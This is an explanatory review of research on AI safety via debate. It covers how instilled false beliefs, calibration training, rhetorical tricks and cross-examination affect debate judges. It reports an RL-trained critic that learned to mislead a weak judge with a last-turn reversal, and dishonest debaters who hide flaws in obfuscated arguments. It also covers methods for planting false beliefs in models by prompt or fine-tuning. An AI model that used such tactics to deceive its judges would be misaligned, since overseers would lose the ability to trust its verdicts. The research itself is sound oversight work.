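Debate moved both groups further towards the belief they had started with, while consultancy moved both away from it. Neither change in the first two rows is significant on its own (p = .50 and .13), but the changes under consultancy and on the related question are. The same pattern appeared in seven other sets of runs, in which AI judges read a debate alone before voting or discussing it. Debate therefore probably does strengthen the judges' starting beliefs, but only slightly.

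Under consultancy, Claude gave up about a fifth of the answers that matched its belief, whether the belief was true (41 of 184) or false (36 of 178). The consultant evidently persuaded the judge some of the time, but didn't help it tell true beliefs from false ones.

Debate changed judges' answers most when their first answer had contradicted their belief. Claude first gave the right answer 26 times despite having the false belief, and it abandoned 23 of those answers after the debate. It corrected only 13 of its 172 wrong answers.

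The design of the debates may explain this. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue from the matching general statement, so the debater defending the true claim about Frontier also argued that exascale computers exist. A judge with the false belief might have chosen the right answer at first because it missed the connection, until the debate showed it which answer its belief implied. The results on the related question fit this explanation, because the judges answered it more in line with their assigned belief even though they had read no arguments about it.

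### Differences between models

Other commercial models responded differently to the same prompt. With the true belief, all of them became more accurate after a debate. With the false belief, the results varied:

| Judge given the false belief | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% | 40 of 191 (21%) | 7 of 7 |
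| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% | 42 of 163 (26%) | 24 of 35 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% | 12 of 186 (6%) | 9 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% | 13 of 172 (8%) | 23 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% | 6 of 165 (4%) | 28 of 33 |

Debate can correct an instilled belief, as it sometimes did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. But both models corrected a smaller share of wrong answers than the people with a false general belief, who corrected 13 of 36. Every model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, also gave up most of the right answers it had reached despite its belief.

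Confidence fell by 1 to 8 points after the debate in all five models, under both beliefs. For Claude and GPT-5.2, it fell slightly even as more of their answers matched the false belief. Human judges' confidence, by contrast, rose after a debate.

### Judges without an instilled belief

Developers would not normally give an AI judge a false belief, so the results for unmodified models matter more in practice. Carro and colleagues found a significant improvement in only one of these models, GPT-5.2, which rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% under debate, just short of significance, and from 84.4% to 76.6% under consultancy.

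Claude's accuracy dropped because it reversed 17 of its 162 right answers (10%) and corrected only 5 of its 28 wrong ones (18%). The break-even formula in the previous section implies that those rates would help a judge whose initial accuracy was below about 63% and harm one that started above it. GPT-5.2 did better on both counts, correcting 13 of its 30 wrong answers and reversing 2 of its 168 right ones.

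All three small open models lost accuracy, and Gemma-3-4B lost the most, falling from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of the loss came from the models favouring whichever argument came first, not from beliefs. Without any instilled belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. The order effect persisted when a belief was added. Gemma with the true belief scored 94.8% in one order and 29.3% in the other. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect.

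Qwen2.5-7B became more entrenched in a false belief instilled by all three methods. Its accuracy fell from 30.7% to 4.1%, its confidence rose from 93 to 98, and it made no corrections.

### Obedience or belief

The most serious objection to these experiments is that judges that stuck to the false answer may have been following instructions rather than showing something like confirmation bias. The system prompt told them to keep to their assigned perspective throughout. The final prompt told them to take their earlier belief into account and not to rely on general knowledge, but allowed them to change their minds if the debate gave "sufficiently strong reasons". Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may read these instructions as conflicting.

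Claude changed its answer more often in consultancy than in debate, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that it was following its instructions to hold the assigned view. When the only adviser argues against that view, the judge has to answer the arguments by itself or give in. In a debate, one side always defends the view, so a judge that is following instructions can cite that side's arguments.

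Broader research on instilled beliefs gives some reason to doubt that a prompt produces anything like conviction. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared ways of making Llama 3.3 70B accept false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. Given the most convincing of 20 system prompts for each fact, the model used the facts in related tasks but often abandoned them when a second model argued against them for four turns. Its internal representations of these facts also differed from those of facts it had learned in training. Fine-tuning the model on tens of thousands of invented documents that treated a fact as true produced much sturdier beliefs, except when the fact was blatantly absurd.

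Slocum and colleagues' model faced a single opponent, which makes their test closer to consultancy. Claude's instilled beliefs also weakened in consultancy, so this result may not contradict Carro and colleagues' finding that prompted beliefs survive debate.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested how Qwen3-8B, another small open model, responds to a false fact in its prompt. The model often used the fact but almost always named the prompt as its source. They also translated its intermediate activations into words and found terms such as "false" and "wrong" much more often than when the prompt contained no fact. They then fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of false facts, each paired with a prompt that stated the fact. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt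 rose from 9% to 86%. The internal signs of disbelief largely disappeared, although the model still abandoned the fact under pressure more easily than a model fine-tuned on a single fact.

Neither study tested debate judges, but their methods suggest a better experiment, in which researchers instil the belief by fine-tuning and leave out the instruction to keep it. If the judge still held the false belief after the debate, obedience would be a less likely explanation. Sutradhar and Roger's version would suit this experiment well because one fine-tuned model could take on a different belief for each topic.

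### Knowledge and the gap in ability

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so the debates gave them little new information. This fits the results of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat having the judge answer alone when only the debaters could read the source text, but it made little or no consistent difference when the judge and debaters had the same information.

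This explains the small gains among unmodified judges better than it explains why judges given a false belief so rarely corrected their wrong answers. After a debate, GPT-5.2 corrected 43% of its own mistakes but only 4% of the wrong answers it gave when it had been given the false belief. Its training was the same in both cases. It may have been less confident in its own mistakes, which would make them easier to correct, but the instilled belief or the accompanying instructions must account for much of the difference.

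The gap in ability between judge and debater may also have been the wrong size. A judge nearly as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them, and a much weaker one can't follow their arguments. Carro and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to Claude Opus 4.5 and the small open models too far below it. They measured the gap by general benchmarks and did not vary it separately from the choice of model, so this remains a guess. It also fits GPT-5.2 poorly, since that model started at almost the same accuracy as Claude but gained from debate. Kenton and colleagues suggest, more simply, that models may get far more practice at answering questions directly than at judging debates.

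The two teams' results may also differ because they gave their judges different kinds of belief. General views about COVID-19 barely predicted which claims the human judges got wrong, and the same may be true of the personas. Rahman and colleagues' prompt did not tell judges to ignore what they knew. Carro and colleagues chose general beliefs that pointed directly to one of the two answers and told the judges to set their other knowledge aside.

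### From instilled beliefs to human ones

Giving an AI judge a belief lets researchers test a protocol under controlled conditions. If adding one sentence that states the belief to the model's prompt changes its verdicts on the same debates, the protocol has failed to make the verdict depend on the arguments. Researchers can run this test thousands of times and also find other faults, such as a judge's preference for whichever argument comes first.

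An AI judge that is given a belief is a poor substitute for measuring how people respond. A person's belief usually rests on memories, trusted sources and other beliefs, and giving it up may be embarrassing. A model given a one-sentence belief has no such support for it and no embarrassment to avoid, and it may have contrary knowledge from training. Claude's beliefs were also stronger, with confidence before the debates averaging about 85, compared with 58 for the human judges. A remedy that fails on an AI judge might still work on people with mild opinions, and one that succeeds might fail on people who care about being right.

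The commercial judges in these experiments are also no longer the newest models. They range from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to models from late 2025. Using an older judge isn't necessarily a flaw, since the judge in a debate stands in for the weaker party. But newer models might more strictly follow an instruction to keep a belief, or might recognise a false belief more easily. The five tested here differ too much to show which is more likely.

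## Training judges to be calibrated

People who say they are 90% sure of something should be right about 90% of the time. Many are right less often and never find out, because nobody keeps count. In calibration training, a judge reads a debate, states a credence (the probability they assign to an answer), then learns which answer was correct and receives a score. After enough debates, the judge can compare how sure they felt with how often they were right. Judges who have seen many of their confident opinions turn out false might be less sure of the next one.

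### A score that rewards honesty

Judges would learn to exaggerate their confidence under a badly chosen scoring rule. Suppose a judge earns one cent for each percentage point they put on the correct answer. A judge who is 60% sure earns 52 cents on average by saying 60%, but 60 cents by saying 100%.

The Brier score removes this incentive. For a single verdict, it is simply the squared gap, and lower is better:

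| Credence in the chosen answer | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

A wrong verdict is penalized two and a half times as heavily at 95% confidence as at 60%. Reporting 95% instead of 60% improves a judge's score by about 0.16 if the verdict is right and worsens it by about 0.54 if it is wrong, so it improves the expected score only when the judge has more than a 77.5% chance of being right.

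More generally, if a judge's real credence is *p* and they state *q*, the score they should expect is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The number the judge states doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second term is zero only if they state what they believe. A judge who is 60% sure can therefore expect a score of 0.24 by saying so and about 0.36 by claiming 95%. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) uses a version that adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every score, but judges still do best by stating what they believe.

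### Effects on a strong prior

In the earlier worked example, a judge who read the debate in a biased way reached the true answer when they started out 60% sure of the false one, but not when they started out 90% sure. Feedback could lower the judge's starting confidence from 90% to 60% if it taught them that they are right only 60% of the time when they feel 90% sure before a debate, though their reading would still be biased.

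That is the hopeful case, and it depends on the judge learning about the opinions they hold before debates. If the score covers only the final credence, a judge who started at 90% may just lower their final credence in the false answer, for example from 82% to 64%, and the false answer would still win. The change would help only if developers rewarded debaters according to the judge's probabilities, because the honest debater would then get 36% of the credit instead of 18%.

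A judge can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring every debate. Suppose a judge's prior beliefs are right on 70 of 100 questions. If the judge repeats those beliefs with 70% confidence every time, their calibration is perfect and their average Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). A second judge follows the debates, says 90% on 60 questions and gets 54 of them right, and says 60% on the other 40 and gets 24 right. This judge is also perfectly calibrated, but is right 78 times and scores 0.15. The Brier score therefore rewards using the debate as well as being calibrated. But a judge can't tell from a bad score whether they were too sure, missed an argument or dismissed one unfairly.

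Judges also need many debates to notice that they are overconfident. A judge who says 90% but is right 70% of the time will typically get 7 of 10 such verdicts right. A well-calibrated judge would do that badly about 7% of the time, so the overconfident judge could blame bad luck. Bad luck is a much less plausible explanation for 14 right out of 20, because a well-calibrated judge would do that badly only about 1% of the time. Sessions in the COVID-19 experiment averaged 11 minutes, and at that rate 20 debates take more than three and a half hours. Collecting 20 verdicts at 90% would usually take longer, because few judges will be that sure every time.

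Calibration training requires questions with known answers. Developers want to use debate on questions whose answers they don't know, so they would have to hope that the habits judges learn in training carry over.

### Superjudges

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, treated judge quality as something researchers could study and improve. Their model was the Good Judgment Project, in which some amateurs consistently predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals for years. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could similarly find, train or assemble "superjudges".

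Irving and Askell suggested finding good judges by comparing candidates' verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time, or of known experts. Researchers need an answer key to test such a filter, though it is most useful if it works without one. Irving and Askell also warned that a filter could bias the choice of judges. For instance, selecting people who agree with other judges would favour those who share a common false belief.

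For training, they listed practice, peer review, lessons on avoiding bias, tournaments, and argument mapping, in which people diagram how an argument's premises support its conclusion. They left open which would work best. They also distinguished judging ability from knowledge of a subject. Expertise often fails to transfer from one field to another, but skill in evaluating arguments might. If it doesn't, good results on questions with known answers are little evidence of how well judges will do on the questions developers care about.

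Irving and Askell also wanted judges to recognise which questions they can't judge, so that developers could avoid training AI systems to answer those questions. Calibration would help with this even if it never changed a verdict, because developers would know not to rely on a verdict if a calibrated judge were only 55% confident in it.

Training also has to work against strong opponents, so testing it with unpractised liars can overstate how well it works. The time it takes matters too. Irving and Askell thought that aligning an advanced system might take tens of thousands of people, and giving 10,000 judges 20 practice debates each would take more than 35,000 hours.

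### Lessons from forecasting

The best evidence that such training can work comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. Mellers's group tested a short course in probability that taught forecasters to correct common biases, ask how often similar events had happened before, and average several estimates when available. The training made forecasts more accurate, and Irving and Askell report that it still helped one to two years later.

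Debate judges should benefit from the habit of asking how often similar events have happened. A judge can ask how often claims that sounded this plausible have turned out to be true, rather than whether the claim sounds true. That rate may be lower than the judge expects on questions with deliberately plausible false answers, like those of Carro and colleagues.

Other parts of the result may not carry over. The course combined several lessons, so it doesn't show what a judge would gain from scores alone. Forecasters also work mostly from news and data that nobody chose to mislead them in particular, whereas a dishonest debater tailors arguments to the judge. Learning to start from better base rates improves a forecaster's prior, but weighing a rebuttal fairly is a different skill.

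### Judges on a leaderboard

Judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* received something close to calibration training. Between February and August 2023, 19 people at New York University, most of them undergraduates from its debate team, took turns as judges and debaters. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read, though they could show the judge short quotations.

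Judges gave a credence before the debate and again after each round, and decided when to stop. Their final score was:

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Higher scores are better, with a maximum of zero. The logarithmic part is strictly proper, like the Brier score, but penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A judge who gives the wrong answer a probability of 60% loses 1.32 points, one who gives it 95% loses 4.32, and one who gives it 100% loses infinitely many. While choosing a credence, judges could see what they would score if either answer was correct.

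The score determined a judge's place on a leaderboard but not their pay, which was hourly. A ranking encourages honest credences less reliably than paying per point, because a judge who has fallen behind may gamble on extreme credences to catch up. After each debate, the judge learned the correct answer and filled in a feedback form. The group also met regularly to review debates that had gone wrong, but they mostly discussed tactics, such as pressing a consultant for more quotations, and spent less time on how confident to be.

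| Sessions with human debaters | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judges' accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

Researchers calculate expected calibration error by sorting verdicts into bands of stated confidence, here 10 points wide, and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. This error was about 11 points after a debate and 17 after a consultancy. Debate judges tended to be too cautious below 90% confidence, but above 90%, judges in every condition were overconfident. When debate judges were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

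This lowered their scores. A judge with 84% accuracy who said 84% every time would average −0.63 before the penalty for extra rounds. The debate judges averaged −0.89, and the penalty explains at most 0.14 of the difference. In consultancy, always saying 74% would have averaged −0.83 before the penalty. The actual average was −1.24, and the penalty explains at most 0.20 of that difference. Even though these judges had scores on the screen and saw the correct answer after every session, they would have scored better by stating their average accuracy every time than by varying their credence as they did.

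Michael and colleagues gave feedback to all the judges, so it is unknown whether the feedback improved their judging. Practice probably doesn't explain why debate beat consultancy, because the consultancies came later, when judges had more experience. The mix of participants also changed over those months, but debate's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for differences between judges.

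The experiment also did not test whether feedback weakens a strong prior, because judges rarely started with one. In 91% of debates, the judge's starting credence was between 45% and 55%. Still, the researchers found that in 29% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. That is only about seven debates, but it suggests that someone with no opinion about a story can still have misleading assumptions about how people behave.

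The results give some support to selecting judges. The better half of the judges were each right in at least 90% of their debates, and the top two judged 36 debates between them without a mistake. Some of that was luck, since the researchers' statistical model implies a narrower spread, with a fairly good judge (one standard deviation above the average) right about 90% of the time and a fairly poor one about 79%.

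Michael and colleagues proposed giving judges calibration training and continuous feedback as a next step. They also wanted to train and test judges on questions where people hold strong false beliefs. That would address the problem of prior beliefs directly, but they had not yet tried it.

### Four rhetorical tricks

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested judges who had much less preparation. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges knew the story only from what the debaters told them.

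The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement. In some versions the debater kept returning to the facts from its opening speech, a form of anchoring. In others it used logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon or needless length. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and the innocent suspect in the other half. Before showing a rewritten debate to people, the researchers tested it on six AI models and kept it only if at least one switched to the rewritten side and none switched away from it.

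Of the 369 people in the analysis, 297 judged a manipulated debate and 72 an unmanipulated one. In the manipulated debates, judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a trick and 49.7% when the other speaker did. Half of this gap, 8.6 points, is the average shift towards the side that used a trick (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The tricks seemed to work about equally well, with estimated shifts from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but no single trick had a statistically significant effect.

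Speaking order mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. In the debates without tricks, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used a trick. The tricks may therefore have mostly helped the second speaker offset the first speaker's advantage, though 72 judges are too few to be sure.

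Every judge first did the same short practice debate, learned the correct answer and read an explanation of how to compare the two sides' evidence. Liu and colleagues did not vary this step, so nobody knows whether judges would have done worse without it. It also fell well short of calibration training, because one practice debate can't show judges whether they are overconfident, and the 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict didn't depend on how sure they were.

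Judges with more experience of judging or taking part in debates were no more accurate. Judges who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who knew them least. Judges who were familiar with the trick were as likely to choose the side that used it as those who were not.

The 88 judges who noticed the trick in the debate itself, correctly naming the manipulated side, were no more accurate than the other judges (52% and 51%). They had chosen that side less often (48% of the time, compared with 63%), but it was telling the truth half the time, and discounting it was then a mistake. The researchers also asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it. Judges weren't good at detecting manipulation, as 49% reported biased behaviour in the unmanipulated debates, compared with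 55% in the manipulated ones.

### Keeping only confident verdicts

If judges are more accurate when they are more confident, developers could discard uncertain verdicts and train on the rest, or give confident judges more weight on a panel. Carro and colleagues tested discarding uncertain verdicts from several of their debate experiments. Accuracy was 61.3% across all verdicts and 74.0% among those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts.

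The same comparison is possible for the other two experiments:

| Experiment | Accuracy of all verdicts | Most confident verdicts | Their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | 84% | Credence of 95% or more | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | 61.3% | Confidence of 75 or more | 74.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | about 52% | 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale | under 50% |

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 29% of the judges were in the confident group, nearly the same share as remained at Carro and colleagues' higher threshold. How strictly each team defined confidence therefore explains little of the difference.

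The tricks are one likely cause. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to argue consistently and briefly but did not give one side a rhetorical advantage. In the detective debates, more confident people were somewhat more likely to have chosen the manipulated side, with the odds rising 19% for each point on the confidence scale. The evidence for this link is weak (p = .048), but it fits with the tricks making people more confident without making them more accurate.

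The tricks can't be the whole explanation, because judges were right only about half the time in the unmanipulated debates too. If people learn nothing useful from a debate, their confidence can't separate good verdicts from bad ones. The detective stories were also deliberately misleading, because the researchers chose as the innocent suspect the person whom readers of the original mystery had most often thought guilty. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another. When a story misleads most people, the confident judges may be the ones it misled most. With only four stories, one or two like that can cancel out any link between confidence and accuracy on the others. Carro and colleagues instead used 100 questions about real technologies, and some confident judges may have recognised a fact they already knew.

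Filtering verdicts by confidence could make matters worse when judges have strong priors. A judge who began 95% sure and ignored the debate will still be confident afterwards, so the filter keeps their verdict and discards that of a judge who wavered after hearing a good argument. Carro and colleagues' judges had weak opinions beforehand, so their confidence afterwards probably came mostly from the debate. On a subject like vaccines, judges' confidence might come mostly from what they already believed. Developers could reduce this problem by recording confidence before the debate and checking how much it changed.

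A filter also changes what the debaters learn. If only confident verdicts count, a debater that expects to lose benefits from keeping the judge unsure, and one that expects to win benefits from making the judge feel certain. None of the three teams trained AI debaters against such a filter, so the 74.0% measures how well the filter works when debaters have no reason to exploit it.

### Checklists

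Liu and colleagues suggest having judges work through a checklist before giving a verdict. For each side, the judge would assess how well the evidence supports the claim, whether the reasoning is valid and how well the debater answered the other side's points. The idea comes from research on courtroom judges and from the scoring sheets of competitive debate. Nobody has yet tested the checklist in AI debates.

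Unlike calibration training, a checklist requires the judge to consider the arguments for both sides, whatever they think of the conclusion. But a biased judge can still give biased answers, much as the Stanford students did when they rated the death penalty studies.

Choosing what to put on the list is also hard. In the detective debates, judges who based their verdict mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. That advantage came almost entirely from a story about a stolen necklace, where 85% of the judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others (63% against 76%). Across the manipulated debates, 69% of the judges who relied on physical evidence chose the side using the trick,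 so relying on it did not protect them from the way a debater presented it.

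## Cross-examination between debaters

Cross-examination lets one debater question an earlier copy of the other and quote the answers to the judge. It changes what the debaters may do, whereas calibration training and checklists try to change the judge. A team at OpenAI came up with the rule in 2019 after watching people argue dishonestly about physics and get away with it.

### Human debates about physics

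Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, describe debates in which people played every part. Two debaters who knew some physics argued over puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one, before a judge who knew less than either. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, because honesty should have a clear, systematic advantage if debate works as the theory predicts.

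At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team worried that paid online workers were rushing, so they switched to smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each question. The debates still didn't work reliably. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had uneven density. The dishonest side stalled by asking what that meant, then added a new question to take control of the conversation. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections each side had answered.

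The team responded by narrowing the debates. Each debater supports an answer with a few short claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the next round covers only one disputed claim. The judge decides the whole debate on the final round. For example, a debater who claims there are nine prime numbers up to 20 (there are eight) might next have to defend the claim that there are five up to 10, and then that two lie between 5 and 10, which the judge can check just by counting.

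But a debater can still evade objections by being vague. The claim that two primes lie between 5 and 10 is true only if the range includes 5, and then the debater has counted 5 twice, because it is also one of the three primes up to 5. A debater who hasn't defined "between" can switch to whichever meaning avoids the latest objection. Judges can't simply punish vagueness, because even honest debaters have to be vague when they have only 250 characters for an argument.

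### How the rule works

Cross-examination has four steps:

1. A debater picks something the opponent wrote earlier, such as a claim or an objection.
2. The debater writes a question about it, of up to 200 characters.
3. A copy of the opponent, in the state it was in just after writing that text, answers in up to 200 characters. It knows nothing about what happened later.
4. The debater can show the judge the question and answer in place of an argument.

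A debater may ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. The judge reads only what a debater quotes, so the questioning takes none of the judge's time.

The copy matters because the current opponent knows which claim is under attack and can choose the most convenient meaning, while the copy has to choose without knowing that. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that the original idea was to make debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, which would take far too long because an argument can branch in so many directions. After a conversation with a colleague, Chelsea Voss, the idea became to question a version of the debater that lacks the later knowledge. This has much the same effect as a complete written statement, but debaters only have to spell out the parts they are asked about.

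The rule also relies on both debaters being copies of the same model. This lets the honest debater predict how an earlier copy of the dishonest debater will answer, and so choose useful questions.

### The melting iceberg

Barnes and colleagues' main example is an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater claims that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

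In fact the water level stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, and losing the air makes almost no difference to the weight. However, more of the ice is now below the surface, in space that the air helped to fill before. The claim sounds right because "the iceberg" has two meanings:

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water level rise? |
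|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | Yes | No, because the ice just replaces the air |
| The ice and the air | No | Yes |

Neither meaning makes the whole argument work. If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest one can claim to have meant only the ice. If the honest debater denies that the water would spill over, the dishonest one can claim to have meant the ice and the air together. The honest debater can try to explain the switch, but Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably in so few characters.

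With cross-examination, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent from just after the original claim whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy usually answers that it means only the ice, the honest debater quotes this and points out that the water need not spill over. If it usually includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge both. If a copy refuses to choose, the honest debater can rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the refusal when the opponent later relies on one of the meanings.

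Asking ten copies of a debater the same question makes a contradiction easy to find. If each copy picks one of two meanings at random, there is a 99.8% chance of getting both answers at least once. But a dishonest debater can also use repeated questions against an honest one. If the honest debater misspeaks in one answer out of 20, asking ten times gives a 40% chance of at least one bad answer to quote. Judges would then have to tell a slip from a lie. Showing them all ten answers would help, but they would have more to read.

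### Contradictions and prior beliefs

Barnes and colleagues designed the rule to deal with vague language and don't discuss judges who favour one side, but it could plausibly also reduce the influence of prior beliefs. Even a judge who is sure that the water will spill over can notice, without knowing any physics, that a debater has used the same word with two meanings. Belief bias makes people rate an argument by its conclusion, but a contradiction gives them a reason to distrust the debater whatever the conclusion is.

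The instructions to judges make this reason stronger. Barnes and colleagues told them to assume at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater caught lying should lose. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, who is 90% sure of the false answer, thinks a liar is ten times as likely as an honest debater to contradict themselves in this way. The odds on the false answer fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 10, or about 47%, and the judge votes for the true answer. But if the judge is inclined to excuse the side they agree with, and treats the contradiction as only three times as likely from a liar, they remain 75% sure of the false answer.

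Cross-examination can also establish facts that the judge would otherwise reject. If both debaters agree on a claim, the judge should accept it. The judge in the earlier example thinks that supersonic airliners never existed, and so dismisses any evidence that American policy restricted them. The honest debater could ask a copy of the opponent whether such aircraft flew in the 1970s. If the copy says they did, the debaters agree, and the judge should accept that the airliners existed.

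The copy could also consistently say that they didn't. A debater who never wavers in defending a popular falsehood gives the opponent no contradiction to quote, and the judge has no new reason to doubt the belief. The honest debater then has to prove that the aircraft existed, as in any other debate. A reader commenting on a later update from the OpenAI project argued that this is the normal case for the most contested questions. In the reader's view, false beliefs come in sets, and people use each one to explain away the contradictions that another creates.

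Judges may also overlook contradictions. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, from July 2026, describes training two copies of a model to debate competition maths problems, one proposing a solution and the other criticising it. In one version, the critic learned to agree at first that the solution appeared correct, then condemn it in its final turn. The judge, the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, increasingly rejected correct solutions. Because the critic had the last word, nobody could point out the reversal. Cross-examination would give the other debater statements to quote, but they would help only if that debater could still reply.

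### Arguments too large to check

In theory, cross-examination extends the range of problems debate can settle from the complexity class PSPACE, in the original proposal, to NEXP, which is believed to be larger. NEXP includes problems whose solutions may be too long for anyone to read, even though each small part is easy to check.

For example, suppose a debater lies about the result of an enormous calculation. Even one stage is too long for the judge to read in full, so in a plain debate the debater can stay vague about what each stage contains. Under cross-examination, the debater's copies must answer questions about any digit at any stage. If their answers conflict, the honest debater can quote the contradiction. If their answers are consistent, some step must be wrong, and the honest debater can lead the judge to the few digits that show it.

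This proof assumes that the honest debater can always find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), found that real debaters often can't. A dishonest debater can build an argument with a fatal flaw in a place that neither side knows. The method starts with a false claim F and any statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater then makes two claims:

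- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can defend each claim by splitting it in the same way, which gives four claims with one false among them, then eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. An honest debater who has to guess which branch to follow each time has about a one in a thousand chance of reaching the false claim.

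Cross-examination can bring out something the dishonest debater knows and is hiding. It doesn't help when neither debater knows where the flaw in the argument is, because copies of the dishonest debater can then answer every question consistently.

The judge can't dismiss arguments for being long, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics puzzles, and each had around 30 steps with less than half of it expanded. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who trusts it and another who is sure it contains a mistake but can't point to it, so a judge with a prior belief has little besides that belief to go on.

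The team ran into the problem by accident when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The honest side was confident that the dishonest answer was wrong, because it seemed to allow a perpetual motion machine. But it could not find the error in the dishonest side's argument, which was based on Bernoulli's principle relating a fluid's speed to its pressure. Barnes and Christiano came to believe that a debater could construct similar arguments that were hard to fault for all the physics questions they were studying, and they gave a few examples. However, Barnes told Filan that they had not shown the problem robustly by experiment.

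They concluded that debaters with limited computing power can settle only questions whose full argument is short enough for a debater to work through. Later designs accept a similar limit. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation while people check only a small, fixed number of steps. But the result requires that the debaters can write out all the reasoning and that people could check it given enough time.

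Another design, prover-estimator debate, avoids the problem under certain conditions. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first full trial of it with trained language models. They reported problems with the incentives even though they had matched the rewards to the theory.

### What is known about its effect

Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", but they did not report accuracy with and without it. They had also changed several other rules over the same months, so even a clear improvement could have had another cause.

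The team also could not test the real rule, because nobody can copy a person. In one substitute, if an answer surprised the questioner, the players went back to the original statement, the opponent settled on an answer, and they replayed the debate from there. This relied on dishonest players not abusing the rules, for example by going back repeatedly to avoid losing. In another version, which the team had not tried when they first described it, each debater had a teammate who knew only the earlier part of the debate and could answer in place of the copy.

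In 2025, AISI's funding programme, The Alignment Project, asked researchers to try to replicate the benefit of cross-examination in experiments with people. It noted that more recent human debates, such as those of Michael and colleagues, had not used cross-examination. Rahman and colleagues let judges question the debaters, but not earlier copies of them. No published experiment appears to have compared the same debates with and without cross-examination.

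Such an experiment would now be easier to run. AI debaters can be restarted from any point in a conversation, so researchers no longer need human substitutes for the copies. They could record each judge's belief, show judges debates about the same questions with and without cross-examination, and count corrections and reversals. They should include questions on which the dishonest side can tell a consistent story, because the rule helps least there.

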